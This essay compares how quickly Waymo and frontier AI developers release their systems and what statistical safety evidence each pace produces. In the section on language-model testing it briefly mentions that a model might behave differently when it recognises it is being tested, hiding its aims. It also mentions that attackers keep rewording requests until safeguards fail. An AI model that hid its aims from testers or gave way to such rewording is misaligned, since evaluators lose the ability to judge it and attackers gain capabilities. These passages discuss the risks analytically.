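OpenAI took four years and five months to get from GPT-1, in June 2018, to the opening of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That is a little over a third of Waymo's development time. Neither figure includes earlier work. GPT-1 used a design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and several of Google's first self-driving engineers had built cars for the US military's driverless-car races in the 2000s.

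Waymo and ChatGPT differ most in how quickly they rolled out. ChatGPT's rollout took about a day, because it was free and anyone with a web browser could sign up on the first day in any country OpenAI served. Those countries covered most of the world, but not China.

OpenAI had been widening access to its models for years before it released ChatGPT. In June 2020 it began letting selected developers use GPT-3 through a programming interface, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. This staged release was much like Waymo's use of trusted testers in San Francisco. The rollout from those first developers to ChatGPT took two years and five months, well under half as long as Waymo's has taken so far.

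The number of users differs even more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, not quite three years after launch. More than a billion people now use AI. Three years after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, people in San Francisco still needed an invitation to ride. By the end of 2025, Waymo had given just over 20 million rides in total, while ChatGPT had forty times that many users in a single week. ChatGPT's growth partly reflects demand as well as availability, but Waymo did not have enough cars to serve that many people in 2023, however many wanted rides.

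Individual models are now released in stages too, but the stages are very short. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within about a week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans began to get it after one day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Two and a half months later, GPT-6.2 Astra went to ChatGPT's work product, the Codex programming tool and developers on the same day.

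*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu said it was available to everyone thirteen days later, on October 13. Waymo's quickest move from invited riders to the general public, in San Diego and Tampa, took six weeks.

Anthropic instead divides access to its most powerful model according to use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This resembles Waymo's practice of opening ordinary streets before freeways, except that Anthropic released Fable to the whole public at once.

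### From months of testing to days

A testing window is the time between when testers receive a finished model and when the public does. GPT-4 is the usual example of a long one. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making the model safer after training ended.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company's staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some of those testing o3, a reasoning model then close to release, had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into the tests. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

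The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, publicly backed up part of the story. It wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent.

The figures of six months and a few days measure slightly different things. OpenAI was still training GPT-4 to behave better during the six months of testing, while the shorter figure is how long particular testers had a particular model. A like-for-like comparison would probably show a smaller drop, though it is hard to see how it could show none. Automated testing also helps only with dangers that someone has already thought to test for. If a person needs two months of trying things out to find a new danger, a faster set of standard tests will not find it in a week.

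It has also become harder to say when a model is finished. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. According to Keverenge, OpenAI believes that some of them used a version without its last-minute improvements. They were product reviewers, and safety testers may have had a later version. Still, OpenAI was evidently changing the model until shortly before its release, so anyone who tested it earlier had a slightly different version. The Financial Times had raised the same concern about earlier models, and OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released.

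Outside testing before release continues. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among those who tested Opus 5.5 in advance. Epoch's data include separate entries for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggests that OpenAI also gave outsiders early access. But readers can learn little from a tester's name about how long the testing lasted. By contrast, anyone can work out from Waymo's announcements how long it kept a city at each stage.

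A company can test several models at once, so short intervals between releases do not prove that testing is short. At OpenAI's median interval of 56 days, a six-month testing window would mean having about three unreleased flagships in testing at any moment. The company would also be releasing models that were no longer the best, because the median stay at the top is seven weeks. Three newer leaders would typically appear in the six months after a leading model finished training.

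## Why did driving take so much longer to release than language models?

Driving took longer mainly because a robotaxi has to be extremely reliable before it is any use, while a chatbot is useful even if it makes frequent mistakes. Once Waymo's cars were reliable enough to open to the public, the company still had to build more of them and get permits, which slowed the rollout.

### From a perfect ride to a product

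Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. He recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the drive was basically perfect and that he thought the technology was very close. The public could not hail a driverless Waymo for another six years. Karpathy also mentioned a much earlier demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

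He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. The table applies this rule to a service that provides 500,000 trips a week, roughly Waymo's size, with a goal of six nines.

| Trips without a failure | Failures per week | Share of the work done |
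|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | one third |
| 99.9% | 500 | one half |
| 99.99% | 50 | two thirds |
| 99.999% | 5 | five sixths |
| 99.9999% | one every two weeks | all of it |

Going from 99 to 99.9999 percent adds four nines and makes failures 10,000 times rarer. At 99 percent, two thirds of the work remains, but the system would look finished to most people who tried it, since it would have a 60 percent chance of completing fifty trips in a row without a failure. The later nines also prevent far fewer failures for the same work. The step from 99 to 99.9 percent prevents 4,500 failures a week, and the step to the sixth nine prevents four or five.

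Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, and four take between seven and ten years. That roughly matches Waymo's history, since it opened in Phoenix six years after his ride and to everyone in San Francisco after ten. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many nines it had in 2014.

The number of nines also depends on whether one counts trips or miles. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. One mistake in 400,000 miles is a success rate of 99.99975 percent per mile, between five and six nines. The seven-year figure can't be right for an ordinary driver, who would need closer to thirty years to drive that far.

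Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) that the really hard problems are in the "remaining 0.0001%", the same 0.0001% that six nines (99.9999%) leaves over. He probably didn't mean the figure literally.

### How much faster software improved

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares the rate of AI progress in driving with that in other fields. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculated horizons from existing benchmarks by estimating how long people need for the tasks and fitting a curve that relates a model's success to task length. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. In driving, the horizon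 doubled about every 20 months.

The driving figure comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human has to supervise. METR used data from surveys and tracking apps on the average distance the cars went before the driver had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the time by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because a system that fails at random every 100 minutes on average has an even chance of lasting 69 minutes.

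Each added nine of reliability is a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings. At 20 months per doubling, one nine takes five and a half years, two to three times as long as Karpathy's guess implies, and four nines take 22 years. At the rates METR found for software and reasoning, a tenfold improvement takes seven to 20 months.

The Tesla data are weak because owners may switch the system on only where they trust it. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed to include it. Benchmarks are also easier to improve on than real work, because they take few resources to run and score. So the comparison supports the claim that driving improved more slowly, but not a precise estimate of how much more slowly.

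A horizon based on succeeding half the time is also poor evidence of whether a system could run a taxi service. Where METR lacks detailed data, it assumes a curve on which the odds of failure rise about 1.8 times whenever a task doubles in length. On that curve, a model with an eight-hour horizon is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes, and 99.9999 percent reliable only on tasks of a few milliseconds. METR also mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that implies errors occur at a constant rate, which would change the figures to seven minutes and four hundredths of a second. The fractions of a second shouldn't be taken literally, because they lie far beyond any data. But on either curve, the model is very far from 99.9999 percent reliability on any practical task.

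### Nobody to catch the mistake

Driving needs so many nines of reliability because a single failure can kill someone. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that AI in the physical world has "no click reboot or reload or refresh". Failures are more dangerous at higher speeds because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. A car at 65 miles an hour carries about three and a half times as much energy as it does at 35.

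Users can make up for a less reliable system by checking its output. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and its user catches nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.5 percent of its answers do any damage. This checking reduces harmful errors tenfold without any improvement to the system. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi doesn't catch the car's mistakes, so the developer has to make the driving system itself that reliable.

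A company can also start selling a driving product much earlier if it keeps a person at the wheel, as Tesla did. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that a general model retrained to steer might be enough for a driver-assistance product, since the number of nines of reliability needed is "drastically lower" when a human supervises. Waymo decided against selling such a product because its test drivers had stopped paying attention.

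Chatbot users stop paying attention too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, mentions lawyers who had to admit that their AI had made up cases they cited.

Karpathy suspects that Waymo relies on human checking more than people would guess from the empty driver's seats, though he said he knew nothing specific about its system. Remote staff help the cars, and he said the industry had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. Dolgov said the cars do all their real-time computing on board, so remote staff can probably help a car that is stuck or confused but are unlikely to prevent a crash that is a second away.

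### Why larger models were not enough for Waymo

Waymo used each major advance in AI as it came along. In his conversation with George, Dolgov described the neural networks that greatly improved image recognition around 2012, and then the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He said each gave the company a huge boost, "but they're just not enough". New technology makes it easy to build a great demonstration but helps much less with the rarest situations.

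In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Thirumalai explained that the company has replaced many small models with a few large ones and finds that they improve with more data and computing power, much as language models do. But Waymo doesn't use end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns raw camera images directly into steering commands. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

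Driving took longer partly because engineers can't easily see how a neural network reaches its decisions. Waymo therefore added a separate safety system that checks every path the main software proposes against the laws of physics and traffic rules, and can block it.

Another reason is that driving software has to react quickly. Models that combine vision and language are good at interpreting strange scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. But they are poor at spatial reasoning and too slow to control a car, which travels 29 meters a second at 65 miles an hour. Waymo uses their output as hints for a faster system that does the driving. That system has to fit on the car's own computer, so Waymo trains very large models and then uses them to train smaller ones.

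Waymo also had to build much of its own training environment. Dolgov said that a model trained only to imitate human drivers doesn't cope with rare events. It also has to train in a simulator where other cars and pedestrians react to what it does, while another model, called the critic, evaluates the result. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the driver, simulator and critic as products of the same underlying model. The simulator has to reproduce how often events happen as well as how they look. If grills fell off trucks a hundred times too often in simulation, the results would be a poor measure of the risk on a real freeway.

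This account is plausible, but Thirumalai's post gives no figures for how far the end-to-end systems fell short. Axios also pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants from regulators favor a company with years of testing and road data. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all pursuing end-to-end driving. Karpathy expects Tesla's approach to scale better, though he spent five years working on it. These companies disagree with Waymo about the most efficient way to reach very high reliability, and a rival could settle the question by running a large driverless service with a comparable crash record.

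### Cars, permits and blame

According to Dolgov, Waymo had about 3,000 cars in March 2026 and gave about half a million rides a week, or about 24 per car per day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 6,000 cars. Waymo has to buy each one, fit it with sensors, and keep it clean and charged. Karpathy thinks the fleet is small because the service isn't yet economical. Dolgov said the newest set of sensors and computers costs a fraction of what the previous one did.

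Waymo could save money by using only cameras, as Tesla does. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dolgov argued in a 2026 talk that cameras alone could only "approximately match" a human driver. Cold climates require additional hardware to heat and clean the sensors before the software can drive through a winter.

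A language model needs expensive data centers, but one data center can serve people in dozens of countries, and the developer can instantly switch its capacity between users. Patel pointed out that an extra session with a model costs far less than an extra car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

Permits added months to Waymo's rollout in California, and the company still has to get them place by place. A chatbot developer doesn't apply to each city or state before people there can use it.

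Waymo also bears more of the blame for mistakes than a chatbot company does. It owns the car, writes the software and runs the service, so when its car causes a crash there is no driver to share the responsibility. With a chatbot, much of the responsibility falls on the user. For example, the lawyers with the invented cases had to answer for them in court rather than the company that made the chatbot.

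Cruise lost its California permit after one serious crash that it wasn't open about. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse on X. The AI Futures Project notes that Grok was soon back online and that millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Much of the difference in treatment is because Cruise's car had hurt someone. But California also had a permit it could take away from Cruise, while xAI had never needed one to release Grok.

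### Agents that act without review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program and installing it, often without anyone approving each step. It therefore has to be more reliable than a model whose user checks each answer. If each step works 99 percent of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99 percent raises the task's success rate to 99 percent.

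Karpathy argues that serious software already resembles driving, because one mistake can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel adds that AI reaches a tolerable number of errors much sooner than a person does. If a coding agent made a catastrophic mistake only once in seven years of full-time human work, or about 14,000 hours, ten thousand copies working at human speed would make one every 84 minutes on average.

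Agents have an advantage over cars because they can often undo their mistakes. A coding agent can work on a copy of the program, run tests and go back to an earlier version, so the tests replace the user's checking. This works only where a computer can recognize a correct result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Driving is the best comparison for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or leaking private data.

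Patel objected to the whole analogy because much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Giving an agent a new kind of job might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that models generalize that well. Waymo's recent growth partly supports Patel, since the company added ten cities in eleven months once its core system worked. But Dolgov said Waymo could not put its San Francisco system on the streets of London without first collecting local data, adapting the software and validating it again.

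Agents might need similar validation for each new job. An eight-hour time horizon can't replace that validation, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, rather than someone who knows the job well. Developers or customers also have to decide to hold back an agent that isn't ready, since no shortage of cars or missing permit will delay it.

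### Does the release date matter?

Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects depends more on people and organizations than on the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but even if it finds new drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed or always desirable, and would look for ways to speed up trials. They also think caution can hold back progress, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

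In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this took two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round. A larger fleet also encounters rare events more often. At the roughly four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in March 2026, an event that happens once in a million miles occurs about four times a week, but a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week would wait about two years to see it once.

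The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that this argument accounts only for the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones set the speed of adoption. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Most of these people didn't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. The group also argued that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades show only how inefficiently AI has learned from data, and that this efficiency can improve.

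The comparison with teenagers is weak because they have watched the world for sixteen years before their first lesson, they usually start with an adult beside them, and society tolerates a crash rate from them that it would not accept from a robotaxi company. The figures on doctors and lawyers are stronger evidence, but a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still makes the decision, while a Waymo passenger has handed over the whole task. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then, but a hospital may still take years to let a model decide anything alone, even though people can ask it for advice on the day it comes out.

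How much the release date matters therefore depends on where the harm would come from. If most of it would come from hospitals and banks handing decisions to models too early, their own caution can slow adoption after a release, much as Waymo's staged rollout does. But someone who wants to use a model to break into computer networks doesn't need an institution's approval and can start as soon as the model is available.

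## How much safety evidence does each pace produce, and what does waiting for it cost?

Waymo's slow rollout has produced strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, after almost six years and more than 270 million driverless miles, there still wasn't enough evidence to tell whether they kill fewer. A popular language model gets more use in a day than Waymo's cars have had in their history, but this use is poor evidence about the model's rarest and worst failures. Waiting for better evidence also means that people keep dying of causes the technology might have prevented.

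### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system has run *n* times without a failure. If each run independently has the same probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher failure rate, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. So 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, though the true rate may be far lower.

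In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so a fleet with two deaths would need about 580 million miles.

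More ambitious claims take much longer to prove. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for an imagined fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and for Waymo's fleet at its recent rate of six million miles a week.

| What the miles would show | Miles needed | 100 test cars | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 11 months |
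| Death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 28 years |
| Death rate 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 500 years | 36 years |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20 percent better and requires the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With five billion miles, the chance would be only 50 percent. A bigger advantage is much easier to detect. If a fleet's true death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, 580 million miles would give a nearly 87 percent chance of showing that the fleet was safer.

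Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up much faster. A fleet can show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, but it needs 161 million miles to show that it is 20 percent better.

Waymo opened to the public before it had proof about its death rate. Its researchers published a comparison with human drivers in 2024 that covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only a death rate more than 39 times the human one. The slow rollout limited how many people were exposed while the evidence came in. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that no developer could "drive their way to safety" before release, and they recommended simulation, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence arrives. Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona,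 with its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes its crash data, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. Compared with humans driving the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

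Waymo's crash data comes from reports the company must file under federal rules. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault and whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. The human data used for comparison comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo weights the human data toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police.

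| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Those figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the 95 percent interval around that 82 percent reduction is 79 to 85 percent. The figures also imply three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, and the interval for that reduction is 85 to 99 percent. Waymo may be undercounting its most recent serious crashes because it doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

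The choice of benchmark therefore adds more uncertainty than chance, which adds little. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's advantage looks much larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Los Angeles (65 percent). Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be very large, at about 74 percent instead of 82.

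The benchmark also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, more than four months after these data end.

An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, reviewed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study relied on mileage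 data that Waymo releases voluntarily and other robotaxi companies don't publish. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale ..."

### The dispute over the record

In January, Zipper (2026) collected the main objections in a Bloomberg article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo controls what it shares. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash data, though nobody outside Waymo had yet done the full comparison. Its writer disclosed being married to a Google employee. The insurance institute's study appeared six months later and largely answers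 Liu's objection about the lack of unbiased analysis.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving car safety, objected that Waymo's cars are often empty. A regular taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger about half the time, so it averages 1.5 people. A robotaxi that carries one person half the time and is otherwise empty averages 0.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the two crashed equally often. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats also can't explain the 93 percent fall in crashes that injured pedestrians.

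Another complaint, made in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, is that the benchmark is too easy because it compares new robotaxis, full of safety equipment, with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with Swiss Re, that included a second benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. In 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars and 92 percent fewer than all cars, so the age of the cars evidently explains little of the difference. Drunk and distracted drivers may explain more, but robotaxis replace the drivers who are actually on the road, so the average driver is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to admit Waymo.

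The evidence on deaths is much less conclusive. By late 2025 Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a red light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and then another car hit him. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the rate of about one per 80 million for American drivers. As The Argument pointed out, this counts a whole death against Waymo for every fatal crash it was involved in, while the human figure divides each death among all the vehicles involved. Raifman's method would give human drivers one fatal crash every 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo's rate. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one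 per 270 million miles.

With so few deaths, the result depends on how they are counted. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles. At six million miles a week, Waymo would not reach that total until late 2031. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

A dispute in New York in July 2026 had the same weakness. A report by a Hunter College research program and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) pointed out that one third of the evidence was the crash at the red light, in which the Waymo was empty and standing still. If the finding rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 because of chance alone. Three crashes are too few to distinguish Waymo from drivers who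 would have had two, although they are enough to distinguish it from drivers who would have had 58.

### Do old miles count for new software?

For a comparison with AI, Koopman's most important objection is that Waymo keeps changing its software. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might explain why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo would not address her suggestion directly, but said every major update goes through testing and review.

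Waymo defends pooling its versions by arguing that researchers do so with other safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. The results have also been stable. The insurance institute found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about the first 50 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 82 percent at 170 million miles in March, and the same figure at 271 million. The latest 100 million miles must therefore have been about as safe as the earlier ones. Waymo says it had added airport trips and more complex areas in between.

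If the safety evidence had to be reset for a new software version, the time needed to rebuild it would depend on the kind of harm. Over six million miles, which Waymo drives in a week, human drivers would have about 23 injury crashes and Waymo would have four at its usual rate. A new version that was no safer than human drivers would therefore stand out within a week. For serious injuries, the 3/*n* rule requires 14 million miles without one, which would take between two and three weeks. For deaths, it would take 11 months, and Waymo may well have changed the software again by then. Waymo can therefore check each version for injuries, but to judge deaths it has to assume that new versions resemble old ones.

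Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety. Until then, he expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time. He may be right about the public, but most safety decisions are based on weaker evidence than the injury record already provides.

### The same arithmetic for a language model

Suppose a developer tests a new model 100,000 times and finds no harmful result. The upper bound on the harm rate is then 3 per 100,000 uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, a plausible assumption for the largest services, it could cause up to 30,000 harms a day.

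| Test runs without a harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Harms a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The test can't distinguish a model that causes no harm from one that causes 30,000 harms a day. To rule out more than one harm a day, a developer would need three billion test runs without a harm.

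Running more tests is far easier for a language model than for a car, since a computer can run them in parallel and score many of them. It is harder to make the tests a random sample of real use, as the formula assumes. Developers write tests before they know what people will do with the model, and they usually have days or weeks to run them. A model might also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, in which case even three billion clean runs would prove very little about its safety. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on AI developers' haste, worries that an advanced system could hide its true aims in this way, and notes growing evidence that today's models have begun to recognize their situation.

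### Why a billion uses a day don't settle it

A fast release works well for finding common and obvious faults, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. A model with a billion uses a day collects more trials by the first evening than any laboratory could run, and a day without harm would bring the bound down to 3 in a billion. If a new model refuses ordinary requests or produces broken code, its developer will hear about it within hours.

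A staged release gets much of this benefit at lower risk. Suppose the true rate is 3 harms per 100,000 uses, the highest rate consistent with the 100,000-run test. Giving the model to 1 percent of users for a day would cause about 300 harms, compared with 30,000 if everyone had it. Those 300 would be plenty to reveal the problem if people noticed them.

Harms from AI often go unreported, because a conversation leaves far less evidence than a crash. A crash leaves damage, a sensor recording and a legally required report. A person who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with later illness, and a security hole in a program may go unnoticed for months. If developers learn of only one harm in a thousand, a billion uses without a report lower the upper bound on the harm rate only to 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 harms a day. Even on the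 road, drivers don't report around half of all crashes, according to the insurance institute.

Adversarial users violate the assumption of random sampling. Few people on the road are looking for situations in which a Waymo fails, but people who want a model's help with a cyberattack try one wording after another until something gets past the safeguards, and then they can reuse it and share it. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary requests can occur nearly every time for someone who knows the trick, so years of harmless use by everyone else don't put a limit on the failure rate for attackers.

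OpenAI and Anthropic also release a new flagship model about every two months, so Koopman's odometer resets about six times a year. Sixty days at a billion uses a day is ample time to find faults that appear immediately, but far too short to find harms that take six months to emerge. By then, most users have moved to a newer model. Evidence about the old model still counts to the extent that the new one resembles it. Waymo can point to a steady injury rate across versions, but a new AI model is meant to do things its predecessor couldn't, and some of its dangers may come from those new abilities.

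The bound is least reassuring when a single event would be catastrophic. Suppose that AI systems have been in wide use for 24 months without a catastrophe. The number of conversations is irrelevant if the danger comes from a rare combination of a capable model and a determined group of people. If each month counts as one trial, this record is compatible with a risk of up to 12 percent a month. No sensible person would accept such a risk, and the first evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself. By contrast, a robotaxi crash usually harms a few people, and the company can study it and change the software, although Kalra and Paddock mentioned cyberattacks as a new source of serious crashes.

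### What waiting costs on the road

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked how many more people would die if self-driving cars were held back until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people would buy the cars, how fast the cars would improve and how much people would drive.

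The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* summarizes the difference as thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

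The example shows why delay always loses in the long run. By the time the cautious country admits its first car, the other country has had equally safe cars for five years and a 20-year start in adopting them. Waiting buys nothing, because the model assumes that cars improve mainly by driving on real roads. Waiting would look better if an early crash turned the public against the technology. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote both RAND reports, said that such a backlash could bring the industry to a halt and cost the most lives of all, and that the right moment for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company and had worked on Google's project, and said this had no influence on the research.)

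The two RAND reports are also hard to put into practice together. A rule that admits cars once they are 10 percent safer requires a way to know when they are. Showing a 10 percent lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles by the first report's formula, or more than 160 years at Waymo's present mileage. The second report acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator would have to rely on injury data and simulation, or wait for an advantage as large as Waymo's.

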